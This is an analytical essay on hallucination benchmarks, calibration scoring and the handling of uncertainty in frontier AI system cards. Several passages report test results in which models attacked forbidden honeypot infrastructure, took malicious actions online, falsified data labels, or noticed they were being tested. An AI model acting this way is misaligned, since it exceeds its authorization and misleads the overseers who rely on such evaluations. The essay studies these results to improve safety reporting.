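Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives results on version 1.1 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon and for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, adds Claude Fable 5.1. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The setting in brackets controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Figures with a tilde are calculated from the published ones, and rounding could shift them by a few points.

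| Model (effort setting) | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or not attempted | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | ~5% | ~37% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | ~65% | ~17% | ~17% | 48 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | ~2% | ~50% | 46 | 4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | ~22% | ~10% | 46 | ~69% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | second to Claude Fable 5.2 | – | – | – | 59% |

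Argon and Fable 5.1 have the same net score, but Argon answered about half the questions and was almost never wrong. Fable 5.1 gave far more correct answers and about ten times as many wrong ones.

The articles give no margins of error for these scores. If the questions were a random sample, the 95% margin would be about two points for Carbon's net score and three for Opus 5.5's. Carbon's six-point lead over Opus 5.5 is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but Opus 5.5's two-point lead over Argon could be. The gap between Argon's hallucination rate and Carbon's is also much larger than sampling error would explain.

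Grading errors matter most for the model with the fewest mistakes. Argon's 2% comes to about 60 wrong answers. If the grader had marked 1% of Argon's correct answers as wrong, those 15 or so would make up a quarter of its recorded errors. Artificial Analysis uses a single grader here. For some of its other tests, it uses a panel of three judges from different developers to reduce bias towards related models, though short factual answers leave less room for such bias than essays do.

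Memorisation is less of a concern. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions and found a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points. Models that had memorised the public answers would have scored noticeably higher on the public questions.

The version of the test can matter more than any of this. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published four weeks before the Carbon results, reported a hallucination rate of 15% for Argon on version 1. On version 1.1 it was 4%. Argon's accuracy barely changed, from 50% to 48%, so its wrong answers must have fallen from about 7.5% of all questions to 2%. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate fell only from 51% to 50% between the two versions. Some of Argon's errors in September may have come from faulty questions, but the published figures do not separate the effect of repairing questions from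 that of removing or adding them. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores across the two versions.

*Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) presented Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate, although Artificial Analysis had placed it second to Argon. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a "hallucination rate" of 2%, while Artificial Analysis measured 51%. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of OpenAI's launch post that OpenAI's figure was originally 4.2% and dropped to 2% within hours. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its "best estimate of available model performance". A correction of that size can't explain the gap with Artificial Analysis's figure, so the two companies must have been measuring different things under the same name.

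### Two models with almost the same score

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, with no partial answers.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 24 | 16 | 36 | 24 ÷ 40 = 60% |
| Model B | 40 | 6 | 54 | 34 | 6 ÷ 60 = 10% |

The models have nearly equal net scores, but model A's hallucination rate is six times as high. They could be the same model with different instructions about when to answer. Model A gives 38 more answers than model B, and only about half of them are right (20 right, 18 wrong). Its net score is just two points higher because each wrong answer cancels a right one.

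Neither figure measures calibration, because neither uses the model's confidence. Model A was right on 60 of the 84 questions it attempted, or 71%. If it had stated 71% confidence in every answer, its average confidence would have matched its accuracy, whereas at 99% it would have been overconfident by 28 points. Its net score would be 36 and its hallucination rate 60% in both cases. Model B was right on 87% of its attempts, but it could also have been badly miscalibrated, for example by stating only 60% confidence in each answer, and its hallucination rate would have been just as low.

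Even a perfectly calibrated model can have a high hallucination rate. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts one, an answer with probability p of being right adds p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 to the expected net score, so the best policy is to answer whenever p is above 50%. A perfectly calibrated model that followed this policy and attempted 84 questions with an average confidence of 71% would, on average, get model A's results, including its hallucination rate of 60%.

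The rate can also rise when a model learns something. If model A learned the answers to ten of the questions on which it now abstains, it would get 70 right and 24 wrong and abstain on six. It would make no new errors, but its hallucination rate would rise from 60% to 80% because the denominator would shrink from 40 to 30. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50% on version 1.1, and GPT-6.2 Astra's was 59%. The newer model may guess more, or it may have learned facts on which the older one abstained. For Carbon and Argon, the accuracy figures show that most of the difference comes from errors. If Carbon had made no more errors than Argon, its higher accuracy would have raised the rate only from 4% to 5%. The rate instead rose to 11% because errors more than doubled as a share of all questions.

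A very low hallucination rate also does not show that a model knows much. A model can get one by abstaining on nearly everything it does not know, even if that is most of the test. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis's version 1 leaderboard listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%.

The test measures whether a model chooses well between answering and abstaining. This is related to calibration, since a model that could not estimate its own reliability could not choose well. But under the net score, the model only has to judge whether each answer is more or less than 50% likely to be correct. A model that reported 99% confidence in every answer above 50% and 1% in every answer below it would make the same choices as a calibrated model and earn the same score. Jackson and colleagues' term "knowledge calibration" is therefore looser than the definition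 of calibration as a match between confidence and accuracy.

Artificial Analysis already collects some of the data a calibration measure would need. According to its methodology, it prompts each model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very difficult questions. The company reports only the share of correct answers, overall and for each half of the test. It could calculate a Brier score and an ECE from the responses it already has.

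### Scoring that does not reward guessing

AA-Omniscience addresses a problem that OpenAI's Adam Kalai and colleagues described in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* in September 2025. Right-or-wrong marking gives a model no reason to abstain, so developers who choose between versions of a model by accuracy will tend to keep the ones that guess.

Kalai and colleagues argued that adding a few specialised tests of hallucination would not be enough, because the larger number of mainstream tests would still reward guessing. They wanted to change how those tests are marked. Their proposal is to state a confidence target t in each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, and the question also spells out the marks. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. For an answer with probability p of being right:

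Expected score = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so a model that wants the highest score should follow the instruction. A target of 50% gives a penalty of one point, which is AA-Omniscience's net score. The penalty is three points at 75% and nine at 90%. Marking the two example models under each rule, with their answers unchanged, gives these totals:

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
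|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy only) | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 50% | 1 | 36 | 34 |
| 75% | 3 | −12 | 22 |
| 90% | 9 | −156 | −14 |

Model A is better as long as a wrong answer does less than about 1.1 times as much harm as a right one does good. Above that, model B is better. Someone brainstorming quiz questions might prefer A, while a pharmacist checking a dose should prefer B.

The same exercise changes the ranking of the real models. With a three-point penalty, Carbon would score about 44, Argon 42 and Opus 5.5 only 13. With a nine-point penalty, Argon would lead with about 29, ahead of Carbon at 16, and Opus 5.5 would fall to about −91. These totals assume that the models would give the same answers whatever the penalty. A model told that it would lose nine points for each error might well abstain more often, and the proposal would test how much more often.

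Running a test at several targets would also come closer to measuring calibration. Suppose a model answers some questions when the target is 75% but abstains on them when it is 90%. If the model estimates its own reliability accurately, between 75% and 90% of those answers should be right. Testers could check this for every pair of neighbouring targets and get a rough reliability diagram without asking the model to state its confidence. Kalai and colleagues call this property behavioural calibration. Measuring it this way has the advantage of testing how a model acts on its confidence, but each extra target requires another full run of the test.

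The proposal leaves open who chooses the target. Artificial Analysis sets it at 50% for the net score but uses a different rule in its Intelligence Index, the overall ranking that gets most of the attention. According to Artificial Analysis, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. Model A would earn 10 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.40 = 8.0 of the 15 available points, and model B would earn 10 × 0.40 + 5 × 0.90 = 8.5. Model B moves ahead, although its net score is lower. Argon overtakes Opus 5.5 in the same way, with about 9.6 points against 9.0.

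The index weights also change when a guess pays off. With accuracy a and hallucination rate h, one more attempt raises a model's index score only if its chance of being right exceeds

1 ÷ (2(1 − a) + (1 − h))

This comes to 48% for model B, close to the net score's threshold, and 83% for model A. A model that is already accurate and guesses often would therefore gain from becoming much more cautious. A mainstream ranking now includes the penalty, which partly addresses Kalai and colleagues' complaint. However, HLE-Diamond makes up another 10% of the index and gives no credit for abstaining.

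The results also suggest that marking rules explain only part of why models guess. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all compete on the same public tests, yet Argon's hallucination rate is 4% and GPT-6.2 Astra's is 59%. Accuracy-only leaderboards therefore do not force every developer to train models that guess. Developers evidently have considerable freedom in how cautious they make a model, which is a reason for them to report what they chose.

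### Anthropic's honesty figures

The honesty section of Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a net score of 0.57 and fewer abstentions than for the earlier Claude Mythos 5. The section has no reliability diagram, although Anthropic's researchers published such diagrams in their 2022 work on what language models know.

Artificial Analysis subtracts wrong answers from right ones. If Anthropic does the same, its 0.57 corresponds to 57 on Artificial Analysis's scale. Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5.1 at 43 on version 1 and 46 on version 1.1. Anthropic's higher figure is not evidence that it inflated its model's score, because the questions, the effort settings or the instructions about abstaining may have differed. Artificial Analysis also tested Fable with a "default fallback", apparently a substitute model that answers when Fable's safeguards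 block a question. Readers can't meaningfully compare the two companies' figures without knowing that all these conditions match.

A net score alone also doesn't show how often a model answered wrongly or abstained. One model could reach 0.57 by getting 57% of questions right and abstaining on the rest, and another by attempting every question and getting 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong. Someone who always checks the model's answers might prefer the second model, but someone who can't check them would be much safer with the first.

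The drop in abstentions is hard to judge for the same reason. Suppose a new model attempts ten questions on which its predecessor abstained, and gets six right and four wrong. Its net score improves by two, but users now receive four false answers to questions the old model declined to answer. If the new model got all ten right, the drop would show that it knew more. To tell these cases apart, readers need the shares of right, wrong and abstained answers for both models on the same questions. Even then, comparing accuracy on attempted questions can mislead, because the two models will have attempted different ones.

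### Google's more cautious models

Google's recent models show that accuracy alone can be misleading in a developer's report. On version 1 of the test, Artificial Analysis found that Argon answered 50% of the questions correctly, five percentage points below Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 13 below GPT-6 Astra. Accuracy alone would make Argon look worse than Google's older model, but its net score was 42, one point below GPT-6 Astra's, because it made far fewer errors. Artificial Analysis named lower hallucination as one reason Argon matched GPT-6 Astra on the overall index.

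Carbon then recovered the lost accuracy and more, but made some extra errors. Whether that was a good trade depends on the user. By the calculation above, Carbon does better than Argon until the penalty for a wrong answer reaches about four times the credit for a right one, which corresponds to a confidence target of roughly 80%. Google could let customers choose for themselves by publishing the three shares for each model, along with the test version and the effort setting.

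Google would have to keep the figures up to date as it replaces its models. Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, reported in November that Gemini 4 Neon had replaced Argon in the Gemini app. Users can't assume that Neon abstains as readily as Argon did.

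## Uncertainty in safety tests and risk verdicts

Before releasing a frontier model, a developer has to judge whether it is safe in several respects, such as whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or would ignore limits set by its users. The developer also has to decide how sure to be of these judgements. In their system cards from September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic report some of the test results behind the judgements with error bars and others as numbers alone. They state the judgements themselves almost entirely in words.

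### Intervals and bare numbers

In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for its static jailbreak tests, which use a fixed set of prompts designed to get past a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Other AI models wrote the prompts, which cover biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, to check that Astra could also resist unfamiliar attacks. But the attackers had aimed their prompts at earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to score worse, and even narrow confidence intervals don't account for that bias.

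For another kind of attack, indirect prompt injection, OpenAI writes that the success rate of the model's defences rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. It reports these rates to two decimal places, but the text gives neither an interval nor the number of attacks. If the remaining 0.21% represents two failures in about 1,000 attacks, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.7%, whereas with 210 failures in 100,000 the range would be 0.18% to 0.24%.

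Anthropic's practice is just as mixed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, gives 95% intervals for a virology test with images. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, far above the experts' average of 0.221. Anthropic had recently updated the test's software to work with newer models' reasoning settings. The update reversed the order of two other models, raising the older Claude Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59 and lowering Claude Opus 5 from 0.59 to 0.55. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, which is reasonable when every score is more than double the experts'. Still, an interval that reflects the choice of questions would not have shown that a software update could reverse the order.

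Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 as notable on two longer virology tasks. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one and 0.87 on the other, and the text gives no interval for either. If the 0.81 were the average of 20 runs that typically varied by 0.10, its interval would run from about 0.77 to 0.85. The uncertainty changes nothing here, because Anthropic already applies the safeguards that a dangerous result would call for. It would matter much more if a developer took a score of 0.79 as reassurance.

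### When a test finds no failures

The usual formula for a standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed failure rate and n is the number of trials. If a model never fails during testing, the formula gives zero, however few trials there were. Safety testers therefore need a different calculation when they observe no failures.

After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether its models would attack systems without permission. The test used the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which the model has to capture a hidden "flag". OpenAI planted a second flag, a honeypot, in a part of the test's own infrastructure that the model was not allowed to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI warns that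 this result "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary" in real use.

If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
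| 30 | 9.5% |
| 75 | 3.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 20,000 | 0.015% |

For example, zero failures in 300 trials would still allow a true failure rate of about 1%. At that rate, an agent would fail about 10,000 times in a million such tasks. OpenAI's text does not give the number of honeypot runs, but it reports that Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of them, which requires at least 75 runs. The upper limit on the true failure rate is therefore about 4% or lower, provided the runs were independent.

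Repeated test runs may not be independent. Suppose testers run 30 problems ten times each and see no failures. If all 300 runs were independent, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1%. But if the model's behaviour depends mostly on the problem, the testers have learned about 30 situations rather than 300, and the upper limit would be closer to 9.5%.

Another table in the Astra card shows that a reported rate of 0.0% can be weak evidence of safety. OpenAI put models into simulated workplaces and counted harmful outcomes. Astra disrupted a service in 0.0% of cases, but in 0.3% when OpenAI added a policy telling it when to ask for the user's approval, which should make it safer. The policy probably did no harm. A rate of 0.3% could be one failure in about 300 tasks, and a model with that failure rate would disrupt no service in 300 tasks about 37% of the time. Readers could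 see this if the card gave the number of tasks beside each percentage.

The calculation also covers only situations like those in the test. NIST's distinction between a fixed set of questions and a broader population applies to misbehaviour too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went on to take malicious actions, such as attacking outside open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, Astra did so in 2 of 500. Anyone who took the honeypot result as a general finding about Astra's respect for boundaries would have been badly wrong about the first setting. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might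 be simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this affected Astra's actions.

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, ran far more trials. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The intervals for these rates are about 0.10% to 0.27% and 27% to 46%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. When the prompt explained the harm that false data would do, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, which puts the upper limit on its falsification rate at about 0.015%.

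Apollo nevertheless concluded that the low rates it measured gave no substantial evidence about whether Astra is aligned. Its testing period was short, and Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Discarding half of the 20,000 runs would only double the limit, to 0.03%. The greater worry is that a model may recognise a test without this showing in its written reasoning. If it then behaves better than it would in real use, the measured rate will be too low, and extra trials will only narrow the interval around that rate.

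### A checklist for chemical and biological tests

STREAM (Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is a checklist for developers' reports on chemical and biological tests. Its designers consulted experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The items on model performance include average or maximum scores, measures of uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under alternative conditions. Under STREAM, developers should also state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out.

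*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025. Two analysts independently scored most of the tests, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies could comment on the results.

| | OpenAI o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled confidence intervals on the virology test | no | no | yes |
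| Human scores on the virology test | yes | yes | no |
| Criteria at least partly met on a single test | 11 of 20 on one, 8 of 22 on another | at most 11 of 23 | at most 5 of 19 |

Google gave the best statistical detail on the virology test, but its report met the fewest criteria. The report lacked human scores, so readers could see how precisely Google had measured the model but not whether the result was alarming. Reed and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with experts' scores from other publications and found that it outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

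Their second example is a mistake that confidence intervals can't reveal. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, using questions with a single correct option. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires selecting every correct option, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Both 59% figures may have been accurate, but the easier format may have been unable to separate the models. In the Claude report, one private test on bioweapons had only 33 questions, so a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 17 points. Anthropic also published no sample question from which readers could judge what the test measured.

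None of the three reports included example questions, full details of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or concrete conditions that would disprove the developer's conclusion. These reports were among the most detailed of their time, so the typical report probably left out more.

Anthropic's current card fills some gaps. It includes intervals for the virology test, which the Claude Opus 4 report lacked, along with human scores and a stated threshold for each automated test. However, the first version of STREAM leaves out red teaming, in which people probe a model for dangerous uses, and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. Anthropic now relies heavily on this kind of evidence to judge the most dangerous biological capabilities.

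### What the verdicts convey

Anthropic distinguishes two levels of chemical and biological capability. A model at the lower level could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, while one at the higher level could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the lower threshold, so it treats Mythos 5.1 as if it did. It judges "with some uncertainty" that the model falls short of the higher threshold.

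Anthropic would not have reached that second verdict from the automated test scores alone. Mythos 5.1 passed at least one of Anthropic's benchmarks on each of the two automated tests relevant to new weapons. In designing RNA sequences, for example, it outperformed at least three-quarters of the 57 skilled people who had taken the test. Anthropic calls such results necessary but not sufficient and gives more weight to the judgment of experts who worked with the model. They rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's, and none of them gave it a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0.

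Anthropic lists poor technical calibration among the weaknesses it considers disqualifying. The model gave estimates without hedging, and some of its figures for yields and doses turned out to be guesses. Better calibration would help honest users, but by Anthropic's reasoning it would also bring the model closer to the threshold. The experts used a version with the safeguards removed, and Anthropic says the weaknesses may have been more pronounced in that version, which modestly lowers Anthropic's confidence. If so, the tests would make the model look less dangerous than it is.

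"Some uncertainty" could describe a 5% chance of being wrong, which a regulator might accept, or a 35% chance, which it might refuse. Even a probability is not enough without a description of the evidence that would change the verdict. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card that Anthropic published for those two models in November, raises this problem. Graders estimated that the expert teams' plans would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the new model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below the threshold but wanted to know how high a number would have crossed it.

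On misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, Anthropic moved its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It explained the change by its increased uncertainty after reports of incidents in cybersecurity tests. This reasoning is sound, because greater uncertainty can raise a probability even if the most likely explanation stays the same. Suppose that Anthropic had put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, and that the incidents persuaded it there was a one-in-ten chance that the true figure was 1 in 50:

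0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029

The overall probability nearly triples, although Anthropic would still think the original figure was probably right. But readers can't tell whether the real change was this large, ten times larger, or barely enough to change the wording, because the card's summary gives no number for either term. Other institutions have published scales for such terms, but the scales differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10%, while American intelligence agencies use it for 5% to 20%.

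Verbal probabilities are also hard to combine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August document behind the new rating, argues that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower claims, two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". Several weak pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion, but only if they are reasonably independent. Two independent findings that each cut the odds to a quarter would together cut them to a sixteenth, but if both rested on the same observations, the odds might fall only to a quarter. If the report gave numbers, a critic could say which step seems too large.

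Anthropic called a third result "inconclusive". A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards ran simulated influence campaigns and scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic discounted the score because the test appeared saturated and the model had manipulated simulated people rather than real ones. These are good reasons to doubt the test, but the second applies equally to low scores, and a developer that discounts only alarming results will become too confident that its models are safe. Readers also can't tell from "inconclusive" whether Anthropic thinks the model probably crossed the threshold.

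### What METR found in Anthropic's assessments

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk verdicts. Each time, it broadly agreed with the level of risk Anthropic gave but was less convinced by the argument for it.

METR (2026) published the first of these reviews in May. Anthropic had judged the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research to be "very low", partly based on a survey of its staff. METR objected that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the verdict based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

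Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the new "low" rating for misalignment in their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating was right, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their text but did neither.

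The October review explains what the "low" verdict rests on. A verdict that rests on limited capabilities may not hold for the next model, whereas one that rests on good safeguards might last longer. A developer could disclose the basis for a verdict without calculating any probability.

In November, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had said in its September card that it saw no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. It rated the risk as low but said it was less confident than in earlier reports. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from models as of 15 July was low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

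The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is based on eleven weeks of access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR compared growth in an index of model capabilities since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025. METR gave several ranges for the result.

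| What the figure allows for | Growth compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| Statistical uncertainty (95% interval) | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

Two of the lower figures, 1.1 and 1.4, fall outside the 95% interval. A report with only that interval would have understated how much the answer depends on the analysts' choices. METR's overall judgement, 1.3 to 3, is wider because it accounts for those choices, but it is easy to misread. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls it a confidence interval, although METR had offered it as the range of values it would not find surprising.

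The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR may not have found the full cause of the change. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. On the simplest reading, AI alone would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Anthropic can cite these figures to say that AI has not doubled its pace, while a critic can answer that the interval for the overall pace extends well above two. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

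Anthropic's public wording hid how close its estimate of the speed-up from AI was to a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public August report with what METR disclosed about the private one. Anthropic publicly reported a significant speed-up, though "not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

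Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. This seriously limits what outsiders can check. But METR still published its estimate and ranges, so the redactions did not prevent it from reporting its uncertainty. Anthropic could likewise have published "about 2, possibly more" without revealing anything about how it trains models.

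### Forecasts that developers could score

Nobody can easily check whether a developer was right to call a catastrophe unlikely. OpenAI also makes a more modest kind of prediction, called deployment simulation, that later events can prove wrong.

For the Astra card, OpenAI reused the method it had used to forecast GPT-5.6's behaviour, this time on 54,218 coding tasks that models had carried out inside the company. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced a new ending for every task, while another AI model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

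Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, 53% fewer than the 73 GPT-5.6 Sol received. OpenAI gives no interval for this reduction in its text. If the two counts are independent, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 69%, so Astra does better on this measure, but how much better is uncertain. Neither model received a flag at level 4. The calculation for zero failures puts the rate of level 4 flags on similar tasks below about 1 in 18,000, although the monitor could have missed some cases.

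OpenAI also tested how realistic the simulation was by showing a judging model the original ending and a simulated one. The judge mistook Astra's simulated ending for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning did so, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This suggests that test awareness doesn't explain the difference, though the check only covers awareness that appears in the written reasoning.

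The simulation implies about 63 serious flags per 100,000 similar tasks. OpenAI could check this forecast by counting the serious flags once Astra had done 100,000 real tasks. Chance alone, in the simulation and in the real tasks, could put the count anywhere from about 37 to 89. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, the simulated rates were typically off from the real ones by a factor of 1.5, which would mean a count of about 42 or 94 here. A count of 300 would show that the forecast was wrong. The simulation might be flawed, or staff might be giving a more capable model riskier work, which a replay of old conversations can't anticipate.

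OpenAI published a comparison of GPT-5.5's simulated and real behaviour, but the model was already in use when OpenAI made it. OpenAI reports that Astra reasons about how it will be graded or monitored at almost the same rate in production as in the simulation, but gives no such comparison for serious misbehaviour. The card's change log, which runs to 29 September, lists no later scoring of the forecast.

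OpenAI could turn these predictions into a calibration record. It tracks 11 categories of misbehaviour, and before each release it could publish a 90% range for the rate in each one. If the ranges were well calibrated, about ten of the 11 would contain the rate it later observed, and after several releases a pattern of overconfidence would be easy to see. OpenAI already collects the necessary data, since it monitors all of Astra's tool-using traffic inside and outside the company.

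## Proposals to make calibration a standard reporting item

Developers seldom publish forecasts that anyone could score, but they publish test scores with every model. In two papers from September 2026, researchers propose reporting a measure of calibration beside each score. Such a measure is easy to calculate, but it is harder to find one that readers can compare across models and that developers cannot satisfy with uninformative confidence figures.

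### What evaluators would report

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue that good methods for measuring calibration exist but that few researchers outside the specialism use them. They found no calibration figure in the reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They call this an illustration rather than a survey, and the paper contains no new experiments. They want every benchmark result to carry a calibration score, leaderboards to add a column for it, and peer reviewers to treat its absence as a flaw in the method. They also want evaluators to state whether the confidence came from token probabilities, a percentage the model gave, or behaviour such as hedging.

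The proposal covers multiple-choice, short-answer, mathematics and coding tests, where a grader can mark each answer right or wrong. A calibration score needs a mark and a confidence for each answer. The tests provide only the mark, although Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say that most of them already provide both. The confidence has to come from the model, and Meyer and colleagues got ECEs from 0.03 to 0.13 for the same answers when they obtained the confidence in different ways. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense acknowledge that stated percentages depend on how the evaluator words the request, and they call for standard prompts. Until evaluators agree on those prompts, readers could not safely compare the figures in the new column.

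Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, starts from abstention and proposes four changes to tests with discrete answers. Evaluators would

- count correct, incorrect and abstained answers separately, and score models under a range of penalties for wrong answers;
- publish the abstention rate beside accuracy;
- break results down by subject or difficulty, and include questions that a model should decline, such as the current time when it has no access to a clock;
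- report ECE and the Brier score wherever a test yields probabilities.

Ravikumar supports the package with three results from other researchers. In one study, training models to reason made them more likely to call software tools that were not available. In another, smaller models that had to remove sensitive inferences from a text cut at least half of it, while GPT-5 rewrote the affected passages. The third result is a theorem that a system must give wrong answers infinitely often on some classes of problems if it never abstains and answers differently worded versions of a question consistently.

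Ravikumar grants that the three failures have different causes and that today's models may not meet the theorem's conditions, so the claim that all three call for calibrated abstention is loose. The case for the four changes doesn't depend on that claim, because right-or-wrong marking already rewards guessing. Ravikumar also says that new scoring would prove unnecessary if training alone brought a model's error rate below 10% on an abstention test with unanswerable questions.

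### Optional uncertainty fields

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a working system that gathers published test results into a common format and shows readers what is missing from each. By June 2026 it held over 100,000 results for 5,816 models.

| Field | Status |
|---|---|
| Score | required |
| Uncertainty, as a whole | optional |
| Standard error | required once the evaluator fills in that part |
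| Lower and upper ends of the interval | required once the evaluator fills in that part |
| Confidence level, such as 95% | optional |

An evaluator can omit uncertainty, or give an interval of 60% to 78% without saying whether it is a 95% or an 80% interval. The format has no field for a model's calibration, although an evaluator could enter an ECE as a separate metric.

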